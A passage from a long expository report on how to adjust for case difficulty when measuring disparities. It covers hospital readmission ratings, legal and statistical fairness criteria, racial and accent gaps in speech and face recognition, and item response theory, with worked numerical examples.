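Hospital Y's readmission rate is 3 points higher than X's for both kinds of patient, and within each hospital poverty adds 2 points. Y has 40 more poor patients per 100 than X, so subtracting 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points, from the raw gap of 3.8 leaves the correct gap of 3. An analyst who instead pooled all 2,000 patients would find rates of 19.5% for poor patients and 16.1% for richer ones. That difference of 3.4 points overstates the effect of poverty, because most of the poor patients went to Y. Subtracting 0.4 × 3.4, or about 1.4 points, would leave a gap of 2.4, which understates Y's problem. Adjusting for c as well as the 2-point effect would attribute the remaining 3 points to Y's large share of poor patients and leave no gap.

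A large c does not prove that care is bad. If the poor patients at Y face more hardship than those at X, adjusting only for b penalizes Y unfairly.

Medicare's index for adjusting the ratings of private plans follows this rule, as *Understanding the Social Risk Factor Adjustment's Effect on Star Ratings* (Tolpadi, Sorbero and colleagues, 2023) explains. CMS's *2027 Categorical Adjustment Index Measure Supplement* updates the analysis of gaps within plans.

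As with that index, b also includes any worse care that poor patients get from the same provider. *Measuring hospital‐specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities* (Lloren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used a similar regression for the opposite purpose, to expose the within-hospital gap. It covered Medicare admissions from 2012 to 2015 and let the gap vary by hospital.

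| | Raw gap between dual-eligible and other patients | Median gap within hospitals, adjusted for illness |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 5.7 points | 1.12 points |
| Heart failure | 4.0 points | 1.10 points |
| Pneumonia | 3.1 points | 0.60 points |

Lloren and colleagues assume that hospitals can and should reduce the gaps in the last column, for example by providing interpreters. They assume this even for patients whose risk is higher because they live alone. An analyst following the within-provider rule would subtract these gaps before judging the hospital.

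How much the gap varies between hospitals is some evidence about which explanation is right. If the gap came only from patients' lives at home, it would probably be similar at most hospitals. For pneumonia it ranged from −0.9 to 3.6 points, and the variation was statistically significant, which suggests that hospitals can affect the gap. For heart attack and heart failure the variation was not significant, which leaves both explanations open.

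### Applying the rule to AI systems

Suppose ten companies sell transcription software, and the risk factor is a regional accent. Nine of the systems have an error rate 2 percentage points higher for speakers with the accent. The tenth has an error rate 12 points higher for them, because its developers collected no recordings of the accent. The average within-system gap is (9 × 2 + 12) / 10 = 3 points. If an evaluator subtracts 3 points from each system's error rate for speakers with the accent, the tenth system still has an unexplained gap of 9 points.

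With records from the tenth system alone, the evaluator would estimate b as 12 points and subtract all 12, which would excuse the company for its own fault. The evaluator also couldn't estimate c, because one system provides only one value for the share of users with the accent. Even three systems would provide only three values, too few to separate the effect of that share from other differences between the companies.

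Having many systems helps only if their faults differ, because this rule too excuses a weakness that the whole industry shares.

The coefficient c could also have the opposite sign from the one hospital researchers worry about. A company with many users who have the accent may collect more recordings of it and make fewer errors as a result. Adjusting for c would then take away credit for an improvement the company made.

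### Clinical need, preference and income

The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, instead began with the acceptable reasons for treating two groups differently. Its report *Unequal Treatment*, which Congress requested, defines a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to access-related factors, clinical needs, preferences or the appropriateness of treatment. A preference counts only if the patient has a full and accurate understanding of the options. If patients refuse surgery because nobody explained it properly, their refusals may be part of the disparity.

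Researchers often cite this definition as allowing for need and preference but not for income. The original wording is less clear because the report lists insurance and income among the access-related factors it sets aside. McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) adopted the stricter reading in a study of outpatient mental health care among 9,585 survey respondents. They adjusted the health of Black and Latino people to match the distribution among white people but left income differences as part of the disparity. They found significant disparities for both groups, larger than those found with other common methods.

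The two readings can give very different numbers. Suppose one group is 10 percentage points less likely to get treatment, with 2 points due to lower medical need, 5 to lower income and 3 to other causes. The original wording gives a disparity of 3 points, and the reading used by McGuire and colleagues gives 8.

The stricter reading makes sense for measuring how unequally a country treats its patients, because having less money does not reduce anyone's need for care. It is harder to defend for judging one clinic, because the clinic did not set its patients' incomes.

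### Allowable covariates

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, generalises this approach. A covariate is any recorded trait that an analyst might adjust for. It is *allowable* if differences that arise from it are fair, and non-allowable if they are unjust and should count towards the disparity. Jackson's measure is

disparity = Σ P(a) × (rate for group 2 at a − rate for group 1 at a)

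where a stands for a combination of allowable traits and P(a) is its share of both groups combined. This is direct standardisation with strata defined only by allowable traits.

To decide what is allowable, Jackson considers whether anyone can change the trait or its effects, what norms society has agreed on for distributing the good in question, and what the measure is for. His main example is the control of high blood pressure among Black and white Americans. Black patients more often arrive with chronic conditions such as diabetes, partly because they have faced more barriers to care. The right treatment of diabetes in the analysis depends on the purpose:

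- A researcher measuring the gap in patients' outcomes could reasonably leave diabetes unadjusted. Doctors cannot undo a patient's medical history, but they can manage its effects.
- A researcher studying what would happen if doctors chose treatments fairly should allow for diabetes, because it affects which treatment is appropriate. Insurance and education should not affect that choice.
- An outside body that ranks clinics may need to adjust for diabetes, because otherwise clinics would have a reason to avoid complex patients.

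By the same reasoning, an evaluator could adjust for accent when comparing two vendors with different customers, but not when testing whether one vendor's product works equally well for all its speakers.

Jackson's treatment of age is more open to objection. He notes that Black patients are typically younger than white patients, and younger people tend to control their blood pressure better. Leaving age out would hide part of the disparity, so he considers adjusting for age reasonable. If the marginalized group were older, he would accept an argument for leaving age out, because a health system can respond to the needs of older patients. Both choices make the measured gap larger. That may be right for a study meant to find every avoidable disadvantage. In a test that leads to fines, the company or hospital could fairly complain that the rule for adjusting for age depends on which group it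 hurts.

One response is to publish the comparison with more than one set of adjustments. *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* calls the choice of covariates a value judgement and uses two sets. Readers can then see how much the result depends on that choice.

### Conditional demographic disparity

In discrimination cases, courts may have to decide which differences are acceptable. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose *conditional demographic disparity* as a minimum standard of statistical evidence when someone accuses an automated system of discrimination under European law. The disparity exists if

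D_R > A_R

where R is a set of attributes, D_R is the protected group's share of the people with those attributes who got the bad outcome, and A_R is its share of those who got the good outcome.

A hypothetical bank gets 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. In both groups, it refuses 60% of low-income applicants and 20% of the others. Group 1 has 200 low-income applicants and group 2 has 700, so the bank refuses 280 people from group 1 and 480 from group 2. Group 2 therefore makes up 63% of the people refused but 42% of those accepted. This disparity disappears once R includes income, because group 2 makes up 78% of both the refused and the accepted among low-income applicants, and 27% of both among the others.

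The formula does not determine whether R should include income. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage, because judges in Europe interpret equality in context, and a fixed statistical test would not allow that. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of conditioning variables needs a justification from outside the mathematics, and cites earlier warnings that such variables can encode past unfairness.

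Research on insurance pricing shows that the strictness of a fairness standard depends on which differences it adjusts for. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes a standard that requires average premiums to be equal across groups after adjusting for a set of "permitted" variables. If no variables are permitted, average premiums must be the same for every group. If all are permitted, an insurer need only avoid using group membership itself. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) limits the controls to a list of legitimate factors specified in advance, which prevents an analyst from searching for controls that make a gap disappear.

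### Included-variable bias

Controlling for a factor that does not justify the decision can hide discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this *included-variable bias*, the counterpart of omitted-variable bias, which results from leaving out a relevant factor.

Suppose police frisk 60% of the people they stop in one heavily policed district and 20% of those they stop elsewhere, although 2% of people carry a weapon in both places. Four-fifths of the stops of group 2 and one-fifth of the stops of group 1 take place in that district, so police frisk 52% of the people they stop from group 2 and 28% of those from group 1. An analyst who controls for district finds no gap, because police frisk both groups equally often within each district. But the district does not justify the extra frisks, since people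 there are no more likely to be armed.

Jung and colleagues propose *risk-adjusted regression*. The analyst estimates how well each decision would serve its stated purpose, then compares the groups while controlling for that estimate alone. In the example, the estimate is each person's chance of carrying a weapon. Everyone's risk is 2%, so the full gap of 24 points remains. If weapons were more common in the district, the estimate would account for that, but only to the extent that it raised the risk. Finally, the analyst tests how much unrecorded factors could change the result. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and showed that traditional tests of discrimination can mislead.

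This rule is stricter than a list of permitted variables because each variable matters only through its effect on risk. But it requires the decision to have a clear, measurable purpose. Whether someone carries a weapon is easier to measure than whether they would be a good employee. The records can also be one-sided, since police mostly learn who was carrying a weapon by searching people.

### Letting the gap grow with the risk

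Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, argue that risk-adjusted regression can excuse too much. They imagine a tool that labels defendants "high-risk" if their chance of reoffending is above 50%. Everyone in group A has a 51% chance and everyone in group B has a 49% chance, so the tool flags all of group A and none of group B. The *false positive rate*, here the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, is 100% for group A and 0% for group B. Risk-adjusted regression would accept this gap because the groups differ in risk, but Menghani and colleagues consider a difference of 2 percentage points too small to justify it.

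Under their criterion, the gap in false positive rates may grow only in proportion to the gap in true risk:

FPR(S) − FPR(others) ≤ λ × ( p(S) − p(others) )

Here S is the group under examination, FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the average true risk among people who did not have the outcome. The inequality applies when S has the higher risk. Otherwise, S's false positive rate must not exceed that of the others. When λ is 0, the error rates must be equal. A very large λ gives nearly the same results as risk-adjusted regression.

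With λ = 2, the 2-point difference in risk between groups A and B allows a gap of at most 4 points in false positive rates, so the actual 100-point gap fails the test. If the risks were 99% and 1%, the limit would be 196 points and the same gap would pass.

The value of λ depends on how bad people think a disparity is compared with individual errors:

λ = (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative) / cost of the disparity

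To estimate these costs, Menghani and colleagues suggest asking policy-makers to choose between hypothetical systems. Suppose one system wrongly flags 10% of one group and 30% of another, while a second wrongly flags the same percentage of both. A policy-maker might prefer the second until its rate reached 25%, accepting an average rate 5 points higher to remove a 20-point gap. Their formula then gives the disparity the same cost as a false positive. If false negatives also have that cost, λ is (1 + 1) / 1 = 2.

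Menghani and colleagues tested the criterion on COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend. With a threshold of 45% for everyone, the false positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants and 22.0% for others. This violated the criterion for any λ below 3. A threshold of 50% for Black defendants and 40% for others nearly closed the gap, with false positive rates of 34.3% and 32.5%. But the tool would then label defendants with a 45% risk as high-risk only if they were not Black.

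They also examined random thresholds. In the example with risks of 51% and 49%, drawing each person's threshold at random between 25% and 75% would flag 52% of group A and 48% of group B. That 4-point gap is the most that λ = 2 allows. The drawback is that two people with identical risks could get different results by chance.

In simulations where the researchers deliberately biased the predictions against one subgroup, intermediate values of λ were best at detecting subtle bias. With λ at 0, large differences in risk between other groups made the biased one harder to detect. These experiments show that the method can find a known bias, but not which λ is fair. The criterion also takes true risk as given, so if one group has a higher risk because of past injustice, the inequality still permits a larger error gap for that group.

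### Where the rules disagree

A clinic might use software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, flag anyone above a certain risk, and double-book their slots. Flagged patients who do turn up wait longer. Among patients who keep their appointments, the software wrongly flags 30% of poor patients and 10% of richer ones. The average true risk of missing the appointment is 24% for these poor patients and 16% for the richer ones. The software predicts risk accurately, and the main reason for the difference is that fewer poor patients own cars.

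| Rule | Treatment of the 20-point gap |
|---|---|
| Medicare's guidance | Adjust for car ownership if it is unrelated to the software's quality; otherwise report the groups separately |
| Within-provider rule | Subtract the average effect of having no car across many such systems |
| Institute of Medicine's definition, as McGuire and colleagues read it | Count the whole gap, because having no car is neither a clinical need nor a preference |
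| Allowable covariates | Adjust when comparing vendors; a researcher measuring how the clinic treats poor patients could count the whole gap |
| Conditional demographic disparity | Adjust only if a court or another authority accepts car ownership as a legitimate factor |
| Risk-adjusted regression | Accept the gap, because the clinic treats patients with equal risks equally |
| Insufficiently justified disparate impact, with λ = 2 | Reject the gap, because a difference of 8 points in risk justifies only 16 |

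All of these rules depend on a value judgement about which differences to adjust for. Under risk-adjusted regression, a patient's lack of a car can justify a longer wait if it makes a missed appointment more likely. Under the definition used by McGuire and colleagues, it cannot, because poverty does not count as an acceptable reason for worse service. More data could improve the estimates of risk, but the clinic would still have to decide whether patients who cannot afford a car should wait longer.

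## Is the difficulty outside the system's control? Speech and face recognition

Few people on either side of the dispute would blame a system for difficulty its developers couldn't control, but the two sides disagree about how much of the difficulty developers can control. Speech and face recognition offer unusually direct evidence, because researchers can change the recording or the software and count the errors again.

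### Recording quality as a confounder and as a mediator

The same variable can be a confounder in one comparison and a mediator in another. Suppose researchers interview Black speakers in one town and white speakers in another, and happen to use an old tape recorder in the first town. If an arrow means "affects", the errors arise in two ways:

- town visited → dialect of the speakers → errors
- town visited → tape recorder → errors

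The tape recorder adds errors in the first town only because the researchers used it there. It confounds a comparison of how the software handles the two dialects, so the researchers should adjust for it or record the interviews again.

Now suppose a company wants to know how well its phone app serves customers with low incomes:

- low income → old phone → poor recording → errors

Here recording quality is a mediator, so adjusting for it would hide part of what the company wanted to find out. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) recommend testing every group on recordings of equal quality. But they add that noisy surroundings and old equipment are part of real use, and are more common for some groups, such as speakers with lower incomes.

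Calling the old phone a mediator does not settle whether the company controls the errors. If the software has the same error rates for both groups on good recordings, and the same for both on poor ones, then

gap = (difference in the share of poor recordings) × (extra errors on a poor recording)

This is the indirect effect from the first section, for two strata. If 40% of poorer customers' recordings are low-quality, compared with 10% of other customers', and the error rate is 20% on low-quality recordings and 5% on good ones, the gap in error rates between the two groups is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 percentage points. The company has little control over who owns an old phone, but a lot over how many more errors its software makes on recordings from old phones. If training on more of these recordings cut the difference in error rate between low-quality and good recordings from 15 points to 5, the gap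 between the groups would shrink to 1.5 points with the same share of low-quality recordings in each group.

### The 2020 audit of five commercial systems

The best-known evidence on race and speech recognition comes from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using 2,141 clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. The usual measure is the word error rate:

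word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) / words spoken

The average error rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. If we count a transcript as useless when its error rate is above 0.5, 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers' clips had useless transcripts.

Koenecke and colleagues then asked whether the errors came from what people said or from how it sounded. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, since the systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words in both groups' interviews. Word order did not seem to explain it either. Three publicly available language models, which predict the next word in a text, predicted Black speakers' sentences slightly better on average than white speakers'.

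The most direct test used 206 pairs in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said the same short phrase, such as "and then a lot of the".

| System | Word error rate, white speakers | Word error rate, Black speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Apple | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Google | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| IBM | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Microsoft | 0.07 | 0.13 |

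The words were identical, so the gap had to come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to differences in pronunciation and rhythm, which they thought the systems handled badly probably because the training data included too little audio from Black speakers. If so, the difficulty was within the developers' control, like the unfamiliar accent in the first section's transcription example.

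But recording equipment also affects how speech sounds, and the phrase test did not control for it. The white speakers all lived in California, while the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States, and interviewers in one eastern town, Princeville, North Carolina, had used cassette tape. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged this and considered it unlikely to affect their main results.

### How much was the tape?

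Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, examined the effect of recording equipment. They ran OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model, on a later release of the same collection of interviews with Black speakers. Its word error rate was 56% for Princeville, but between 25% and 27% for two places in Georgia where interviewers had used digital recorders. They then ran Whisper on 316 utterances from a documentary film in which Black residents of Princeville gave similar interviews, recorded on professional equipment, and its error rate was 29%.

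This suggests that the tape caused roughly half of the errors in Princeville, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the film shows different people and its editors may have preferred clear speakers. But the original audit's results by location show that tape cannot be the whole explanation.

| Place | Speakers | Recording | Median word error rate | Dialect features per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
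| Princeville | 21 Black | Cassette | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | Digital | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | Digital | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | Digital | 0.18 | – |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | Digital | 0.15 | – |

The last column comes from a linguist who counted features of African American English in 50 clips from each of the three eastern places. Washington and Rochester both had digital recordings from 2016, but the error rate was one and a half times as high in Washington, where people used more of these features. Rochester's error rate was close to Sacramento's. That could be chance, since Rochester had only 13 speakers, but dialect fits the pattern better than equipment does.

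An evaluator should therefore adjust for the use of cassette tape, which was an accident of how researchers collected the interviews, but not for dialect when asking whether the software serves the dialect's speakers equally well. The two effects are hard to separate in these data because the speakers with the strongest dialect were also the ones recorded on cassette.

### Mixed-effects Poisson regression

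Evaluators who want to hold several such factors constant at once can use a regression designed for counts of errors. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, developed one at Facebook, now Meta. ASR stands for automatic speech recognition. For each utterance,

log(expected errors) = log(words) + group effect + speaker effect + θ × nuisance factors

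The log(words) term turns the count into errors per word, since an utterance twice as long should contain about twice as many errors. The group effect is what the evaluator wants to know. If it is 0.69 higher for one group than for another, the first group has about twice as many errors per word (e^0.69 ≈ 2). Nuisance factors are anything the evaluator wants to hold constant, such as age or background noise, and the regression estimates a weight θ for each. It assumes that the actual number of errors varies around the expected number according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts. Logistic regression would not suit these data, because a system that invents words can make more errors than the utterance has words.

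The speaker effect accounts for the tendency of recordings of the same person to go wrong together. The model treats each speaker's effect as a random draw from a bell curve. Without it, an evaluator with 200 clips from each of 20 people would be treating the clips as if they came from 4,000 independent speakers. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) raises this problem about the data from the 2020 audit. Its more cautious method moved the estimates for Black men and white women, the groups with the most extreme estimates, towards the average. The data were not enough to establish that race and gender have a combined effect beyond their separate ones.

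Liu and colleagues tested their regression on simulated data in which two groups had the same true error rate. A nuisance factor that raised errors by about 11% affected 90% of utterances in one group and 10% in the other. A plain comparison of error rates found a statistically significant gap in 83% of 1,000 simulations. The regression found one in 5%, the false alarm rate such a test should have. In another simulation, with 100 speakers per group who differed a lot from one another, the plain comparison gave a false alarm 43% of the time and the regression about 5%.

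Their tests on real recordings compared only men and women and did not control for recording conditions. In one set of audiobook readings, the men's error rate was 0.86 times the women's, and in another it was 1.34 times. Both differences looked significant, but neither was once the model included the speaker effect. The sets contained only 40 and 33 speakers.

*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied the regression to ethnicity. It introduced Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,500 voice commands that 593 paid Americans recorded on mobile devices. For one of Meta's own systems, Black speakers' raw error rate was 1.2 times white speakers' (4.90% against 4.03%). The regression raised that ratio to about 2 and lowered the ratio between men and women from 1.5 to 1.39.

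Those shifts don't show the effect of adjusting for difficulty, because the model that Veliche and colleagues describe included a group effect and a speaker effect but no measure of noise or equipment. A more likely reason for the shifts is that the regression compares typical speakers, while a few people with very bad transcripts can dominate a raw rate. Each regression also covered only one trait. Herron and colleagues object that men in Fair-Speech were far more likely than women to be Black, so some of the gap between men and women probably reflects race. The choice of model matters outside research papers because *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of regression on Fair-Speech to calculate the fairness scores on a public leaderboard.

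In September 2026, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues controlled for noise directly in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*. They estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of each Fair-Speech recording, which compares the strength of the speech with that of the background, and used a simpler linear regression to remove its effect from the error rates of 34 versions of Whisper and related models. After this adjustment, differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34. The ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's also grew in every case, by 15% on average.

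Noise therefore does not explain the ethnic gap in Fair-Speech, and may make it look slightly smaller. This control does not cover echo or distortion, as Ginjala and colleagues point out, so other recording faults could still contribute to the gap.

### Gaps in recent speech recognition systems

Newer systems make fewer errors, but the gaps persist. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine freely available models, including several built around large language models. On Fair-Speech, all nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, 8.5%, but also the largest relative gap between Black and white speakers, because its rate for white speakers was only 2.8%. With Whisper-large-v3, the rates for Black and white speakers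 were 10.3% and 9.4%, close enough that chance could explain the difference.

Differences in wording may explain part of these gaps. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* treats the sentences in Fair-Speech as identical for all speakers, but Veliche and colleagues, who collected the dataset, say that speakers made up their own commands in response to broad prompts.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. It compared error rates for a standard American or British accent with those for the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. For some accents, the error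 rate rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next.

Metzger and colleagues also counted the tests that developers had reported for their own systems. Only 12 of 61 evaluations accounted for a variety of accents at all, while every developer tested standard American English. A developer who never tests an accent will not notice when a new version handles it worse. This is a reason to think that developers cause at least some of the difficulty.

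Larger speech recognition models do not reliably remove the extra errors associated with dialect features. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined two features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers: dropped consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", and missing verbs, as in "she happy". A missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, while a dropped consonant mostly affected the word it was in. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the number of extra errors from each feature did not consistently fall.

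The missing-verb result complicates the 2020 audit's conclusion that the problem lay in sound rather than grammar. Koenecke and colleagues had seen a sign that grammar mattered, since the language model GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor". Both features follow regular rules that people who know the dialect understand easily, so they are hard to describe as a difficulty that no software could overcome.

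### Missed matches and false matches in face recognition

Face recognition software usually compares two photographs and calculates a score for how similar the faces are. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports that they show the same person. A *missed match* occurs when it fails to connect two photographs of one person, and a *false match* occurs when it connects photographs of two different people. When NIST published a study using 18.27 million photographs in 2019, it pointed out that these errors have different consequences. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can usually try again, but a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

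The causes differ too, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises the institute's continuing tests of commercial and academic algorithms. Missed matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. They are more common when lighting is poor, dark skin is underexposed, fair skin is overexposed, or nobody has adjusted the camera for a very tall or very short person. NIST measures missed matches by comparing medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits, so differences in photography can affect the results.

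False match rates differ between demographic groups even when the photographs are good. NIST compares high-quality frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 such comparisons produce a false match overall, then calculates the rate for each group. The algorithms tend to give higher similarity scores to pairs from some groups, and NIST says one possible cause is that the training images included too few people from those groups.

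The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that in NIST's tests the false match rate is often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, although the absolute differences are often below 1 percentage point. NIST's tables, last updated in March 2025, still rank algorithms by the ratio of these two rates.

Both ways of stating the difference are accurate, and which matters more depends on the use. Suppose the false match rate is 3 in a million for one group and 3 in 10,000 for another. A traveller who shows a passport at a gate faces a single comparison, and the difference is negligible. If the police compare a suspect's photograph with those of 10,000 people from the same group, they can expect 0.03 false matches for the first group and 3 for the second. (NIST cautions that some search algorithms do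 not work by repeating single comparisons, so they need separate tests.)

*The Critics Were Wrong*, by the technology think tank ITIF, draws a more favourable conclusion from NIST's earlier data. It reports that 17 of the most accurate algorithms had missed match rates of at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men, and argues that the best algorithms show no significant bias. Those figures support the view that a good algorithm can avoid unequal missed matches, but they do not show that false matches are equal.

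A vendor can plausibly argue that an evaluator should adjust for photo quality when comparing groups' rates of missed matches. The argument fails for false matches, because those rates differ between groups even when the photos are good.

### Who is responsible for a dark photograph?

Suppose the face recognition software at an airport gate misses 1% of matches when a photograph is well exposed and 6% when it is underexposed, whatever the traveller's skin colour. The camera underexposes 5% of photographs of lighter-skinned travellers and 25% of photographs of darker-skinned ones. The software therefore misses 1.25% of matches for lighter-skinned travellers and 2.25% for darker-skinned ones. Adjusting for exposure removes this gap of 1 percentage point.

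The camera maker may be at fault if the automatic exposure responds to the bright wall behind the traveller and leaves a dark face too dark. The airport may be at fault for putting the gate in a badly lit corridor. The software company could also have trained the software on darker images, or programmed it to detect an underexposed face and ask for another photograph.

How an evaluator should treat exposure depends on whose work they are judging.

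| What the evaluator wants to judge | Treatment of exposure |
|---|---|
| Two algorithms in use at different airports | Adjust for it, or run both algorithms on the same photographs |
| How well one algorithm copes with the photographs it gets | Report missed matches separately for well-exposed and underexposed photographs, by skin colour |
| The whole gate, including camera, lighting and software | Do not adjust, because exposure is part of the service |
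| The camera | Compare how often it underexposes each group |

An airport that buys the gate as a single product has no reason to accept an error gap that the vendor has adjusted for dark photographs. The adjustment is easier to justify for a vendor that supplies only the algorithm, but harder to justify if competing algorithms work well on the same photographs.

A quarter of darker-skinned travellers would have to stop for a second photograph, compared with one in twenty lighter-skinned travellers. Retakes might equalise the missed match rates but leave waiting times unequal, so the evaluator would need to count retakes as well as errors.

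### Changing the condition and measuring the gap

An experiment could show how much of a gap comes from the photographs. The airport could photograph every traveller twice, once with the usual settings and once with the exposure set for the face, and run both photographs through the original algorithm and through one trained on darker images. Suppose the new algorithm misses 2% of matches in underexposed photographs instead of 6%. The gaps in the example would be:

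| | Original algorithm | Algorithm trained on darker images |
|---|---|---|
| Usual exposure | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |
| Exposure set for the face | 0 | 0 |

Better exposure closes the gap, which proves that exposure caused it. If some of the gap had remained, that part would have had another cause. But better software also closes four-fifths of the gap with no change to the camera, so the effect of exposure does not prove that the gap was outside the software company's control. An experiment that changed only the photographs would not have shown the effect of better software.

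Speech researchers could do the same by recording each person on a cheap phone and a studio microphone at once. The film about Princeville comes close to such a test, and its better equipment went with fewer errors. But it had different speakers and no white comparison group, so it doesn't show that better equipment closes the racial gap. The number of speakers matters more than the number of clips. Herron and colleagues estimate that if error rates typically vary by 15 points from person to person, reliably detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 35 speakers per group.

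In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala and colleagues made good recordings worse by adding noise, echo, silence and gaps. Moderate noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. Both groups' recordings received the same treatment, so unequal noise cannot explain why the gap widened. An evaluator who adjusted for noise by assuming it affects all speakers equally would get the wrong answer for this model.

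Very severe damage often had the opposite effect on the ratio between groups. When the researchers blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups fell for every model, mainly because everyone's transcripts became bad. The difference between two groups' error rates can grow even when the ratio falls. For example, if the rates rise from 8% and 3% to 20% and 12%, the ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.7, but the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 8.

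A speaker's accent is harder to change than their microphone, so the practical experiment for accents is to change the software and keep the recordings. *Temporal Taxation* reports an experiment in which Ginjala and colleagues removed half the weights from most of Whisper-large-v3's layers, a common way to reduce the computing power a model needs. The error rate on Fair-Speech rose by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers, which more than doubled the gap between the two groups. Another way of shrinking a model, training a smaller one to imitate it, narrowed the gaps between groups in 21 of 27 comparisons. In both cases, an engineering decision changed the gap while the speakers and their recordings stayed the same.

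Developers can also narrow the gap on purpose. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used software that recognises dialects to select additional training recordings, which reduced the relative disparity against African American English by 38.9%. That much of the gap was within the developers' control, but adjusting for dialect would have stopped it from counting against them. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) likewise reduced, but did not eliminate, the gap between Black and white tutors by training a system on recordings of Black speakers.

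What remains after such training may still be within someone's control, because a different method might have removed more. Training can also fail to carry over to new recordings, and a developer who tests only on clips from the original collection would miss this. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on the interviews with Black speakers, its average error rate fell from 34% to 27% on other clips from that collection but rose from 29% to 82% on the Princeville film.

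## Can difficulty be measured apart from the failures being judged?

An evaluator has to decide how hard each case is before adjusting for difficulty. No instrument measures the difficulty of an exam question or how ill a patient is overall the way a sound meter measures the noise in a room. Evaluators usually infer these from past failures or take them from records kept by the people they are judging. Past failures can reflect the fault under study, and errors in the records can create or hide a gap between the rates being compared.

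### Item response theory

Exam designers have a standard method for estimating difficulty, called *item response theory*. An item is a single question. A common formula for the chance that a test-taker answers it correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, measures how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a is 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one a unit below has a 27% chance. If a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%. The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every item.

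Nobody observes ability or difficulty directly, so analysts estimate both from a table of right and wrong answers. They find the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. An item that almost everyone gets wrong therefore gets a high difficulty estimate.

The estimate therefore depends on which systems took the test. Suppose 100 language models all learned mainly from English text, and almost all of them fail an arithmetic problem written in Swahili. The problem gets a high difficulty estimate, although a Swahili-speaking child might solve it easily. An evaluator who adjusted for that difficulty would excuse the models for a weakness they share.

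### Differential item functioning

*Differential item functioning*, or DIF, means that equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be harder for American pupils than for English pupils of the same ability. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, notes that a difference in raw results does not establish DIF, because the groups may differ in the ability the test is meant to measure.

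Differential item functioning (DIF) does not prove that an item is unfair. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 items from school tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF reflected content the tests were designed to cover. If one group of pupils has had fewer lessons on punctuation, punctuation questions may show DIF in a general English test, and removing them would hide the gap in teaching.

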